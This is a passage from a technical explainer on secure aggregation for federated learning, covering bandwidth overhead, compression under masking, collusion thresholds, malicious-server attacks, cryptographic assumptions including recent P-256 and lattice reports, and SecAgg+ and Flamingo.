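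Multiplying the number of clients by sixteen adds only four spare bits per parameter, but the spare bits' share of the upload doesn't shrink as the model grows. With 1,024 clients, each parameter needs ten spare bits, which would add 1.25 gigabytes to each client's upload for a billion-parameter model. A group of ten institutions needs only four spare bits per parameter.

The relative overhead is so high in the 2-bit case mostly because the unprotected update is so small. The client needs ten spare bits per parameter whether its own values have 2 bits or 16, so secure aggregation adds 1.54 megabytes in both cases. Compression therefore saves proportionally less with secure aggregation. Rounding from 16 bits to 2 shrinks an unprotected update eightfold, from 2.1 megabytes to 0.26, but only roughly halves the SecAgg client's total, from 3.64 megabytes to 1.80.

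Weighting updates by the number of examples also increases the amount of data sent. With up to 50 examples per client, each masked value in the first case needs 32 bits instead of 26, which raises the expansion factor from 1.73 to 2.11.

The formula also leaves out smaller costs, such as the signatures needed to protect against a malicious server. Each client receives about two signatures from every other client. At 64 bytes each, a common size, these would add about 0.06 to the first case. Bonawitz and colleagues also say that including the signatures raises the costs only slightly.

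### The choice of baseline

The expansion factor also depends on how the plain client encodes its update. Many systems store model parameters as 32-bit numbers, and a plain client might send its update in that form. Compared with that client, the SecAgg client in the first case has an expansion factor of 0.87, so it sends less data. The saving comes from rounding to 16 bits, which the plain client could also do.

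Another common comparison uses 32 bits on both sides. Mehmood and colleagues call a modulus of at least $2^{32}$ a standard choice for secure aggregation. If the plain client also sends 32 bits per parameter, the masked update is as long as the unprotected one. Only the keys and shares add data, so the total is 1.05 times as large. With 1,024 clients, however, each can use only 22 of its 32 bits for its own value, because the sum must also fit in 32 bits. The factor of 1.05 does not account for this lost precision.

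Counting the model download also reduces the relative overhead, because every client downloads the model with or without secure aggregation. At 32 bits per parameter, the download adds 4.2 megabytes, bringing the total to 6.3 megabytes for the plain client and 7.8 for the SecAgg client, a ratio of 1.24.

The same round can therefore have a factor of 1.73, 1.24, 1.05 or 0.87. The first figure best measures how much data the protection itself adds, because it compares updates of equal precision. The total including the download matters to someone with a monthly data allowance, but it understates the delay, because phones usually upload more slowly than they download. Mehmood and colleagues assume that a 5G phone uploads 2 megabytes per second and downloads 20. At those speeds, the plain client would spend 1.3 seconds on its transfers and the SecAgg client 2.0, about 1.6 times as long, before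 any waiting between rounds.

### What the 2017 prototype measured

Bonawitz and colleagues also ran their protocol between separate data centres, with 100,000 values per client and 62 bits per masked value. Each client transferred 0.95 megabytes in a group of 500 and 1.15 megabytes in a group of 1,000. Doubling the group increased this traffic by only about a fifth because the masked update, at 0.78 megabytes, made up most of it.

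The formula gives slightly lower figures, 0.89 and 1.00 megabytes, probably because it does not include the client identities and authentication data that real encrypted messages also carry.

A full run took about 15 seconds with 500 clients and 28 seconds with 1,000, including network delays and waiting for other participants. These times come from single-threaded Java programs in 2017, so they are a poor guide to the speed of a modern implementation. The byte counts remain more relevant because they depend mainly on the protocol.

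### Dropouts and the server

Fewer than 1% of the clients dropped out of those runs. In separate simulations without a network, Bonawitz and colleagues had clients drop out at the worst moment, after sharing their keys but before sending their masked updates. With 1,000 clients, the server's time rose from 4.9 seconds with no dropouts to 181 seconds when 10% dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did.

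The server spent almost all of this time regenerating masks. With 300 dropouts, it expanded 210,700 masks in 412 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds each. The 10% case required 90,900 masks, also at about 2 milliseconds each. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that a faster pseudorandom generator would therefore speed up the whole recovery.

Dropouts hardly affect the traffic, though. In the unmasking round, each survivor sends one share for every client whose keys are in use, and shares of masking keys and self-mask seeds are the same length. With 1,000 clients, each survivor sends 32 kilobytes however many others drop out. The server generates the long masks itself, so clients don't send them. Total traffic falls a little, because clients that drop out don't upload their updates.

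The server's traffic becomes a problem in large groups. The server relays every message between clients, so its total is $n$ times what one client transfers. The masked updates grow in proportion to $n$, but the keys and shares grow with $n^2$. In the first case in the table, the server handles 3.5 gigabytes of masked updates and only 0.23 gigabytes of keys and shares. With the same model and 16 times as many clients (16,384), the keys and shares grow by a factor of 256 to 60 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 64 gigabytes of masked updates. To avoid this growth, later protocols have each client exchange keys with only a few others.

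### Why compression sits badly with masking

In plain federated averaging, clients can compress their updates heavily by rounding each value to a few bits, or by sending only the largest values and their positions. The server then decompresses each update and averages the results.

Secure aggregation makes it harder to compress updates. A masked update looks uniformly random, and random data does not compress, so clients have to compress their updates before masking them. The server then receives only the sum of the compressed updates. Prasad, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning*, found that decompression has to be linear for this to work, so that decompressing the sum gives the same result as decompressing each update and adding them up.

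Ordinary rounding usually fails this condition because each client picks its own scale. If a stored 3 means 0.3 for one client and 0.06 for another, the sum of their stored values is meaningless. Prasad and colleagues at Meta had the server choose one scale for each layer of the model and send it to every client. This adds almost no data, but it doesn't remove the spare bits.

The formula for spare bits allows for every client sending the largest possible value at once, which hardly ever happens. Prasad and colleagues tested fewer spare bits on an image classifier trained on photographs of celebrities, with 100 clients per round and 8 bits per value. The worst case requires seven spare bits. With none, 2.3% of the parameters overflowed and accuracy fell to 82.1%, from 91.2% without compression. Accuracy was 90.5% with one spare bit and 91.0% with two.

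However, with 4-bit values, the same model's accuracy stayed at around 50% until it had four spare bits, when it rose to 87.3%. In the last failing run, only 0.17% of the parameters had overflowed. A few spare bits can be enough, but the share of parameters that overflow does not reliably predict whether they will be.

A modulus that is far too small ruins training. In *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025), ten clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. With a modulus of $2^{15} - 1$, the model was right 6.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random, compared with 94.3% without secure aggregation.

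Prasad and colleagues also measured how much rounding shrank uploads on three tasks, compared with sending 32 bits per parameter. The celebrity classifier needed 9 bits, including the spare ones, which made uploads 3.5 times smaller with no loss of accuracy. A handwriting classifier needed 8 bits, which made uploads four times smaller, but it had just five clients per round. A model that judged the sentiment of tweets scored 68.5% instead of 70.8% even at 15 bits, which made uploads 2.1 times smaller.

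### Rounding that tunes itself

The scale is hard to choose without inspecting individual updates. A range that is too narrow distorts large values, and one that is too wide makes the rounding coarse. The server can see only the sum, which already includes any such errors.

In modular arithmetic, only the sum of the clients' values needs to fit into the range, and the individual values can be any size. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 64, with values from −32 to 31, and three clients hold 40, −30 and 15. The 40 is out of range and wraps around to −24. The server adds −24, −30 and 15 to get −39, which wraps around to 25, the correct total. If the first client had clipped its value to 31 instead, the total would have been 16.

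Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation*, used this to let the server adjust the scale from one training round to the next:

1. The server picks a random rotation, and every client applies it to its update. Rotating a vector keeps its length but spreads a few large values over all the coordinates, so that they roughly follow a bell curve around zero.
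2. Each client rounds its rotated values without clipping them, reduces them modulo $R$, and runs SecAgg as usual.
3. The server looks at how the coordinates of the sum are distributed. If the range was too narrow, the tails of the bell curve have wrapped around to the opposite side, and from the resulting shape the server can estimate how wide the curve was originally.
4. It then chooses a rounding step for the next training round that lets only a small, chosen fraction of the coordinates wrap around.

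The server undoes the rotation on the sum, and the clients do not have to reveal anything extra.

This can save spare bits because sums are usually much smaller than the worst case. If 1,024 clients had independent values centred on zero, their sum would typically be about 32 times as large as one value, not 1,024 times, so five spare bits would hold most sums instead of the ten needed for the worst case. Real updates are partly correlated because the clients all train the same model, so the saving will be smaller and is worth measuring.

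The small published test simulated 100 devices training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, with ten taking part in each round and a modulus of only $2^8$. A worst-case margin against wrapping would have left each client 4 of those 8 bits. The results include accuracy but no measured bandwidth saving, although 8 bits per parameter is a quarter of a 32-bit upload. Too large a margin against wrapping made the model less accurate because the rounding became too coarse.

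### Sending only some of the values

Leaving out most of the values saves far more data than rounding them, but a pairwise mask cancels only if both clients send the coordinate it covers. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Ergün, Sami and Güler, 2021) reports a test in which 30 clients each sent a random tenth of their values. Only about 10% of the coordinates sent by one client were also sent by another, so the masks on the rest would not have cancelled.

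The simplest solution is for all clients to send the same coordinates. In the version by Prasad and colleagues, the server sends a short seed that every client expands into the same random set of coordinates. Clients mask and send only the values at those coordinates, so SecAgg itself does not change. The random set reveals nothing about any client's data. Sending 10% of the values made uploads about ten times smaller. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.4% for the celebrity classifier, from 70.8% to 68.6% for the tweet classifier, and from 84.8% to 81.7% for the handwriting classifier. At 1%, the celebrity classifier still reached 83.8%, but the tweet classifier fell to 49.3%.

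In Ergün and colleagues' protocol, each pair of clients uses its own shared seed to choose the coordinates where their mutual mask applies, so either both clients include the mask at a coordinate or neither does. To reach the same accuracy as ordinary secure aggregation, clients sent 7.8 times less data on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 times less on handwritten digits.

This method reduces privacy somewhat because fewer clients contribute to each coordinate. If 100 clients take part, 20% of them collude and 10% drop out, ordinary secure aggregation hides each value among about 72 honest clients. If each client sends only a tenth of its values, chosen separately, that number falls to about seven. Having all clients send the same coordinates avoids this drop, but the server then receives no updates for the other coordinates in that round.

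Both methods choose coordinates at random. Sending each client's largest values usually gives a more accurate model, but the positions of those values depend on the client's private data. In a language model, they could reveal which words a user had typed.

In *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Tang, Zhu and Tang, 2026), each client hides the positions of its values by secretly shuffling its coordinates. With no central server, the clients broadcast their masked values and shuffled positions to each other. They then use secret shares of the shuffles, exchanged in advance, to put the sum in the right order without learning where any one client's values belonged. Sending only 1% of the values gave about the same accuracy as sending all of them.

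The scheme's drawback is the amount of data clients must exchange before training. Each client describes its shuffle as an $m \times m$ table and sends every other client two sets of shares of it. Each set contains $m^2/D$ numbers, where $D$ is at most the number of clients that must survive minus the number that may collude. If the scheme is implemented exactly as described, with $m = 2^{20}$ parameters, $D = 100$ and 32 bits per number, each client would have to send about 88 gigabytes to every other client. This exchange does not slow down the upload during training, but it rules out the scheme for models of that size.

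*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) also protects the largest values, using several servers. Its encoding reduces traffic between clients and servers by about 33% compared with secret-sharing the values and their positions directly. This modest saving is relative to another secure method, not to sending a full-length update.

Prasad and colleagues measured the largest savings when they replaced short blocks of parameters with entries from a shared list of typical blocks. For each block, a client sends only the number of the closest entry, which made uploads about 30 to 40 times smaller with little loss of accuracy. The server cannot simply add these entry numbers, because they are only labels, so it needs to know how many clients chose each entry. In this design, a trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated part of a processor) decrypts the individual choices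 and counts them, so the bandwidth saving depends on trusting that hardware.

### Different precision for different clients

In SecAgg, clients with slow connections have little reason to round more coarsely than the rest, because every client has to use the same modulus and so sends masked values of the same width.

An earlier method grouped clients by precision and added up segments of their updates within each group. According to *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (Meel, Ulukus and Tamo, 2026), this reveals partial sums to the server, and if all but one client in a group drop out, it reveals a segment of the remaining client's update. The paper's protocol avoids this by representing every value as a fraction between 0 and 1, with sums wrapping around at 1. A client with 8 levels uses eighths and a client with 128 levels uses 128ths, so their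 values can be added directly. The clients secret-share these fractions, and the server rebuilds only the total.

When ten clients rounded their updates to between 8 and 128 levels, a digit classifier reached about the same accuracy as with plain federated averaging, though its accuracy fluctuated more from round to round. The experiment did not measure any bandwidth saving, and the protocol's communication formula implies a large increase. Every client sends each of the others a share at least as long as its full update. For the 44,426-parameter model in the test, a client using 8 levels would send 378 kilobytes per round. Without protection, its rounded update would take 17 kilobytes, or 178 kilobytes at 32 bits per parameter.

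Splitting values into layers increases the data each client sends. *Progressive-Resolution Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) divides the rounded values into layers of increasing detail so that the server can release a coarse sum before a finer one. Each layer has its own modulus and its own margin against overflow. If 1,024 clients split 16-bit values into two 8-bit layers and allowed for the worst case in both, each layer would need ten spare bits, for a total of 36 bits per parameter instead of 26. The design lets clients merge layers to save some of these bits, and with a single layer it is the same as ordinary masked addition.

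## Whom must the clients trust?

SecAgg clients don't have to trust the server with their individual updates, but they do have to trust that not too many other clients are colluding with it. If the server is malicious, they also need someone other than the server to vouch for each other's public keys. The cryptography must also stay unbroken for as long as the updates are sensitive, which may be long after training has finished.

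### How many clients may collude

Against an honest-but-curious server, the threshold only has to exceed the number of clients colluding with it. A malicious server requires a higher threshold because it can lie about which clients dropped out and so collect both kinds of share for the same client.

Suppose $n_C$ of the $n$ clients are corrupt. Each corrupt client gives the server both of its shares, and each honest client gives only one, so the server can collect at most

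$$2n_C + (n - n_C) = n + n_C$$

shares of the victim's secrets. It needs $t$ of each kind, or $2t$ in all. The attack therefore fails whenever

$$2t > n + n_C,$$

which is the condition under which Bonawitz and colleagues prove security against a malicious server.

If the server acts alone, $n_C$ is zero and the threshold must exceed $n/2$, so with 100 clients it must be at least 51. If up to a third of the clients may collude with the server, the threshold must exceed $2n/3$, or at least 67 with 100 clients. In the earlier example, with 100 clients, 5 colluders and 20 dropouts, any threshold from 6 to 80 was safe against an honest-but-curious server, but only thresholds from 53 to 80 are safe against a malicious one.

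Raising the threshold by one makes room for two more colluders but allows one fewer client to go missing. For 100 clients and a malicious server, the limits are:

| Threshold | Most colluders | Most missing clients | Fewest honest updates in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| 60 | 19 | 40 | 41 |
| 67 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| 80 | 59 | 20 | 21 |
| 95 | 89 | 5 | 6 |

The last column assumes the largest number of colluders. Colluders know their own updates and can subtract them from the sum, so each honest update is hidden in a sum of as few as $t - n_C$ honest updates. With a threshold of 95 and just five colluders, at least 90 honest updates would remain.

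Higher thresholds make rounds more likely to fail when phones drop out. If each of 100 phones drops out independently 5% of the time, about 1% of rounds fail with a threshold of 90, and about 38% fail with a threshold of 95. Colluders can cause more failures by refusing to respond. With a threshold of 67, if 33 colluders don't respond, the round fails as soon as one honest client drops out.

Nobody knows how many clients are colluding, so choosing a threshold involves guessing. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods et al., 2023) assumes that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the whole population, in which case a randomly chosen group contains about the same fraction. That is reasonable if the choice is random, but a malicious server that picks the participants itself can fill the group with clients that collude with it.

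### Fake peers and key directories

A malicious server can attack more easily if nobody checks the public keys, because it can then pose as all of a client's peers. No secret-sharing threshold protects the client in that case, since in a group of 100 the server would hold 99 shares of each of that client's secrets.

The trusted directory of signing keys stops this attack. Each client signs the public keys it sends in round 0, and the others check the signature against the directory. After that, the server can still withhold messages between clients, but it can't forge or alter them.

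Bonawitz and colleagues mostly leave open where the directory comes from. They describe a trusted third party that gives out the keys, or a public bulletin board on which people can register keys only for themselves. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) mentions another option, a verifiable directory such as CONIKS. Its operator regularly publishes a short fingerprint of all the entries. Users check that their own key is listed correctly and compare fingerprints to make sure everyone sees the same list, so an operator that swaps keys risks getting caught.

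SecAgg can also do without a directory if the server is honest when it passes on the public keys. The clients can then set up encrypted channels with their real peers, and a server that turns malicious later can't undo this. According to Ma and colleagues, SecAgg+, the 2020 successor to SecAgg, also needs either an honest server at this step or a trusted directory. Assuming that the server is honest at this step is much weaker than assuming that it is always honest. The weaker assumption would cover a break-in halfway through a round, but not an operator who planned to cheat from the beginning.

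Even a perfect directory shows only that a key belongs to whoever registered it. If the server can register thousands of fake clients, it can group one real client with 99 fake ones, all with valid keys. It can then subtract the fake updates from the sum to recover the real one. A directory therefore has to tie each key to something that is hard to create in large numbers, such as a physical device or a known organisation.

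Willow reduces the problem by requiring a directory only for the small committee that helps the server decrypt the sum, which is much easier to provide than a directory of every phone. Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server could still group a client with fake contributors. They suggest mitigating this with differential privacy, which adds enough noise to the sum to limit what it can reveal about any one client.

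### What the consistency check prevents

With a high enough threshold, a malicious server can't collect both of one client's secrets. But Bonawitz and colleagues warn that it could still reconstruct more secrets than it should by giving each client a different list of survivors, so the consistency check is needed even then.

Suppose five honest clients use a threshold of 3, which satisfies the condition because $2 \times 3 > 5$. All five masked updates arrive. The server should learn only a sum of at least three updates, but it wants the sum of clients 1 and 2 alone. It needs the self-mask seeds of those two, and the masking keys of clients 3, 4 and 5 to remove the masks they share with clients 1 and 2. So it sends out these lists:

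| Client | Survivors, according to the server | Clients whose masking-key shares it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 |

Every list has at least three names, so none looks suspicious. The server gets three shares of each of the three masking keys and five shares of each of the two self-mask seeds. It can then compute $x_1 + x_2$, even though it never has both secrets of any one client.

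The consistency check stops this attack. No list gets more than two of the three signatures it needs, so all five clients stop before revealing any shares.

The check depends on the same threshold condition. To get two different lists approved, the server needs $t$ signatures on each. Corrupt clients can sign both lists but honest clients sign only one, so the server can gather at most $n + n_C$ signatures in total, which is fewer than $2t$. With a lower threshold, the server could split the honest clients into two groups, get a different list approved in each, and collect both secrets of the same victim.

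### No promise of a correct sum, or of any sum

SecAgg guarantees only the privacy of honest clients' updates. A single dishonest client can ruin the result by submitting a false update or sabotaging the protocol.

One way is to send a wrong share during unmasking. In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, the secret 7 had the shares 10, 13 and 16 modulo 31. If the third person reports 17 instead of 16, the server combines this with the first person's share and gets

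$$10 \times 17 + 17 \times 15 = 425 \equiv 22 \pmod{31}.$$

If the secret is a seed, the server expands 22 into a mask unrelated to the real one, and subtracting it turns the entire sum into noise. A server with more than $t$ shares could detect that they don't all fit one polynomial, but SecAgg has no way to identify who caused the mismatch and recover.

A dishonest client can also prevent the server from getting any sum. If it sends the other clients garbage instead of encrypted shares, the honest ones discover during unmasking that they can't decrypt its messages, and they abort as the protocol requires. The server can try again with other clients, but it may not know whom to exclude. Bonawitz and colleagues note that assigning blame is subtle and often adds several rounds to a protocol.

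The newer protocols have similar limits. In Willow, corrupt committee members can stop a round, but they must decide to do so before they see the result. Flamingo's guarantee that the server gets a sum applies only when everyone follows the protocol, and Ma and colleagues put false updates outside Flamingo's scope.

Clients can't check the server's arithmetic. They see only the next version of the model, which a malicious server could compute from any inputs.

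### The cryptographic assumptions

The argument so far has treated the cryptographic tools as unbreakable. In practice, most of them rest on the belief that some calculation is too hard to carry out. The 2017 prototype implemented only the honest-but-curious version, so it had no signatures. If a tool fails, the damage depends on what the protocol uses it for:

| Tool | Choice in the 2017 prototype | What is lost if it fails |
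|---|---|---|
| Key agreement | Diffie–Hellman on the P-256 elliptic curve | The server can compute the pairwise masks and decrypt the shares |
| Pseudorandom generator | AES in counter mode | Masks have patterns, which may let the updates show through |
| Encryption of shares | AES-GCM with 128-bit keys | The server can read or alter shares as it passes them on |
| Signatures | None | A malicious server can invent peers and get around the consistency check |
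| Secret sharing | Shamir's scheme | No amount of computing power breaks it, but $t$ colluding holders can rebuild the secret |

The key agreement must also stay secure after the round ends, because someone who breaks it in 2035 can decrypt any messages kept from a 2026 round. Signatures only have to be secure during the round, since learning to forge them later doesn't let anyone impersonate a client in a round that is already over.

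Security against a malicious server requires stronger assumptions than security against a curious one. Corrupt clients can publish specially chosen keys and watch how honest clients respond. The keys that honest clients share with each other must therefore look random even to an attacker who can see the hashed result of combining an honest client's secret key with almost any other public key.

The proof against a malicious server also relies on the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a table of truly random values. The server chooses which clients to count after receiving their masked updates, so the simulator in the proof has to produce fake masked updates before that choice is made. If the simulator controls the random table, it can choose the masks afterwards so that the fake updates match the sum. Real hash functions are fixed programs that no simulator controls, so this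 proof is a little less solid than the one for a curious server, though cryptographers accept many such proofs.

### Reading old rounds later

A server that keeps records of a round could recover every client's update if someone later breaks the key agreement. After the round, only the pairwise masks still hide the individual updates that went into the sum, and the server has the public keys used to derive those masks.

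In the example with three clients, the server was left with the values 4, 25 and 59 after removing the self-masks. Suppose it later works out client 1's secret masking key from the public one. It can then compute the masks 20 and 41 and get

$$4 - 20 - 41 = -57 \equiv 7 \pmod{64},$$

which is client 1's private input.

If the server also kept the encrypted shares, it could go further, because the keys that protect them come from Diffie–Hellman as well. It could decrypt them all, and Shamir's scheme would then not stop it from rebuilding the secrets of clients whose updates arrived late, or of all the clients in a failed round.

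An honest server can avoid this risk by adding each masked update to a running total and then deleting the update. But clients can't verify that it does so, and an intruder might copy the updates before the server deletes them.

A large enough quantum computer would break Diffie–Hellman, including the elliptic-curve version in the prototype. No such machine exists yet, but the US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

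The threat may also arrive before quantum computers do. On 2 December 2026, NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and didn't name any algorithms. An accompanying advisory asked operators to look for several methods, including all elliptic curves except two larger ones. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", probably by an attack on ordinary computers.

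Hurst (2026) disagrees in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384, one of the larger curves, so the new list would probably look the same without any new attack. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) relays a second-hand report from the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256 was broken, with the caution that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. None of this establishes that P-256 is unsafe. If it is unsafe, a server with old records might not need a quantum computer to read them.

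Replacing Diffie–Hellman would add substantially to SecAgg's traffic. The obvious substitute is ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard from the US standards agency NIST. A medium-strength ML-KEM public key takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for an elliptic-curve key in the earlier traffic formula. With 1,024 clients, each client handles 2,048 public keys, so using ML-KEM alongside elliptic-curve keys would add 2.4 megabytes, more than the 2.1-megabyte update. The expansion factor would rise from 1.73 to about 2.9, before counting the extra encrypted messages that ML-KEM requires. Clients would avoid most of this added traffic if they exchanged keys with only a few others.

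### What the new lattice results mean

Some newer aggregation protocols hide updates with lattice-based encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. In Willow, client $i$ encodes its update as a polynomial $x_i$ and sends

$$c_i = a k_i + p e_i + x_i,$$

where $a$ is a public random polynomial, $k_i$ is the client's secret key, $e_i$ is a small random error and $p$ is a public number large enough for the sum. Adding up these messages gives an encryption of the sum of the updates under the sum of the keys. The committee then helps the server to learn that sum of keys, but no single key.

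The errors are assumed to make it hard to work out $k_i$ from $c_i$, an assumption called Ring-LWE. If it failed, a server that had kept the messages could recover individual updates, just as it could if the Diffie–Hellman assumption failed.

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for solving some versions of Ring-LWE and related problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed it the same day. According to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack requires vastly more computation against ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. It would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of these standards. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary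 computers on mainstream lattice systems.

Lattice schemes of this kind use polynomials with a fixed number of coefficients, called the degree $n$. Cryptographers had expected the exponent in the amount of computation an attack needs to grow roughly in proportion to $n$. In the new attack, it grows like $(\log n)^2$ when the rest of the structure stays fixed. Going from a degree of 256 to 16,384 multiplies $n$ by 64 but $(\log n)^2$ by only about three. Raising the degree therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than people had thought, although the actual amount of computation at either size depends on large constants that this comparison leaves out.

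NIST (2026) stated on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It also urged organisations to move to those standards faster. Neither NIST nor CIRG assessed any lattice-based aggregation protocol or reported a break in one.

But their reassurance doesn't necessarily extend to Willow. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and gain strength by combining more polynomials. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) gives 1,024 as the largest degree in any of NIST's lattice schemes. Willow encrypts updates with degrees from about 1,024 to 16,384, in the same family of rings that the attack exploits. Its designers therefore have good reason to recalculate its security, but no published evidence shows that its current parameters are unsafe.

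Lattices still look like the better choice against a future quantum computer. CIRG points out that breaking existing systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs, and recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography. It also suggests combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Lattices without the special ring structure are another option. The new attack doesn't apply to them, but they are less efficient.

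Willow isn't fully post-quantum in any case. A dishonest client that can see the other clients' encrypted keys could construct an encrypted key of its own that cancels all of them except a victim's, so that the sum reveals the victim's key. To prevent this, clients must prove that they know the key they encrypted. Bell-Clark and colleagues build these proofs on curve25519, another of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects. An attacker who broke that curve could forge the proofs and expose a client in a live round, but would gain nothing from the proofs made in earlier rounds.

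## Can clients exchange fewer messages?

Clients can exchange fewer messages than they do in SecAgg, where every client exchanges keys and shares with every other client over four or five rounds and everyone has to stay online. SecAgg+ limits each client to a few neighbours, which removes most of this traffic, but clients still have to stay online for as many rounds. Newer protocols let a client send a single message and leave, because a small committee helps the server unmask the sum. The clients then have to trust that committee, and some of these protocols also need a key directory or much more computation.

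### The cost of waiting

A SecAgg client can't compute its masks until it has the other clients' public keys, so no client can start until the whole group has arrived. In an example from Bell-Clark and colleagues, ten suitable clients contact the server per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes, and the first phones may leave before the last ones arrive. If each waiting phone had a 1% chance per minute of leaving, about 8% would be gone before the first round began.

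Each additional round adds a wait, because the server has to give slow clients time to respond. Suppose 5% of the clients miss the deadline in each round. SecAgg counts a client's update only if the client completes the first three rounds, so the sum would include about 86% of the clients, compared with 95% if each client had to send only one message. Clients that complete several rounds also tend to have fast phones and stable connections, so the model learns more from them, as Ma and colleagues point out.

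### A few neighbours are enough

Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, introduced the protocol now known as SecAgg+. Each client shares masks with a small random set of other clients, called its neighbours, and gives only them the shares of its secrets. If $N(i)$ is the set of client $i$'s neighbours, the masked update becomes

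$$y_i = x_i + F(b_i) + \sum_{j \in N(i),\, j > i} F(s_{i,j}) - \sum_{j \in N(i),\, j < i} F(s_{i,j}) \pmod R.$$

This is the SecAgg formula with fewer pairwise masks, which still cancel because being neighbours is mutual.

The masks that neighbours share must link all the honest survivors, directly or through others. Suppose six clients sit in a ring and each shares masks only with the two beside it. If clients 1 and 4 drop out, the server removes their masks, leaving client 2 linked only to client 3, and client 5 only to client 6. The server can then compute $x_2 + x_3$ and $x_5 + x_6$ separately. If each client has more neighbours, chosen at random, such a split becomes extremely unlikely.

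Each client's neighbours also hold the only shares of its secrets. If too many of them collude with the server, they can expose the client's update, and if too many drop out, nobody can remove its masks. Suppose there are 10,000 clients, 5% of them collude with an honest-but-curious server, and the threshold for reconstructing a secret is half the number of neighbours. The chance that the colluders can expose at least one client's update in a training round is about 1 in 9,000 if each client has 20 neighbours, and about 1 in 200 billion if each has 40.

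Doubling the number of neighbours therefore roughly squares each client's tiny chance of exposure. The chance that at least one client is exposed grows only in proportion to the number of clients. Going from 10,000 clients to a billion makes such an exposure 100,000 times as likely, but about 14 more neighbours per client would offset this, so the number of neighbours only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of clients.

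The expected rates of corruption and dropout matter much more. If 20% of the 10,000 clients colluded, 40 neighbours would be far too few, because the colluders could expose someone in about one round out of five. Restoring the earlier level of safety would take about 150 neighbours. The threshold has to be well above the number of neighbours likely to collude and well below the number likely to survive. As those two numbers get closer, each client needs more neighbours to keep chance variation from pushing either number past the threshold.

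The neighbours must also be hard for an attacker to predict or choose, or the server could surround a client with colluding clients. Against an honest-but-curious server, SecAgg+ can place the clients in a ring in random order and link each one to the nearest few on both sides, an arrangement called a Harary graph. Against a malicious server, each client picks neighbours at random and tells the server which ones it picked.

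In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020) independently proposed linking each pair of clients at random with the same probability. Their protocol used 20–30% of SecAgg's resources in experiments. But each client's number of neighbours grows roughly with the square root of the total number of clients, so SecAgg+ scales better.

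### What SecAgg+ saves

Bell and colleagues give an example with a malicious server and 10,000 clients, of whom up to 5% are corrupt and up to 5% drop out. Each client communicates with only 3% of the others, or about 300, and the protocol guarantees that the server adds its update to those of at least 5,000 other clients. If the server is honest but curious, a billion clients could take part with the same per-client overhead as a thousand clients using SecAgg.

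For 10,000 clients, the earlier traffic formula gives 2.24 megabytes of keys and shares per client in SecAgg, and about 67 kilobytes in SecAgg+ with 300 neighbours. For a model with a million parameters at 16 bits each, the expansion factor falls from 2.94 to 1.91. Almost all of the remaining overhead comes from the spare bits in each masked value, which SecAgg+ still needs because the sum covers all 10,000 clients.

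The server saves even more computation. If 500 of the 10,000 clients drop out of SecAgg, the server has to regenerate 4.75 million pairwise masks. At the 2017 prototype's speed of 2 milliseconds per mask of 100,000 entries, this takes over two and a half hours. If each client has only 300 neighbours, the server has to regenerate about 142,500 masks, which takes under five minutes.

The privacy guarantee is a little weaker than SecAgg's. Neighbours check their lists of survivors only with each other, so a malicious server can sometimes get different parts of the group to approve different lists and learn several partial sums instead of one total. Ma and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 clients, 20% of them corrupt and 20% dropping out, the server could learn the sums of two separate subsets. Each subset is still large, so the server would be far from exposing any one client.

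By Ma and colleagues' count, the version of SecAgg+ for a malicious server takes six exchanges between the server and all the clients. Three set up keys, neighbours and shares, and three collect, check and unmask the updates. SecAgg takes one fewer because its clients don't have to choose neighbours.

### Keys that last for many rounds

Training a model takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and SecAgg+ repeats its setup in every one. Clients can't simply keep their old keys, because if a client drops out once, the server rebuilds that client's masking key and could use it to compute the client's pairwise masks in every later round.

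Flamingo, the protocol by Ma and colleagues, avoids this with an extra step. Each pair of clients derives a long-term secret from the public keys in a directory. In round $t$, the two clients feed that secret and $t$ into a pseudorandom function to get a fresh seed for their mask. If one of them drops out, the server learns only that round's seed, which reveals nothing about the long-term secret or the other seeds.

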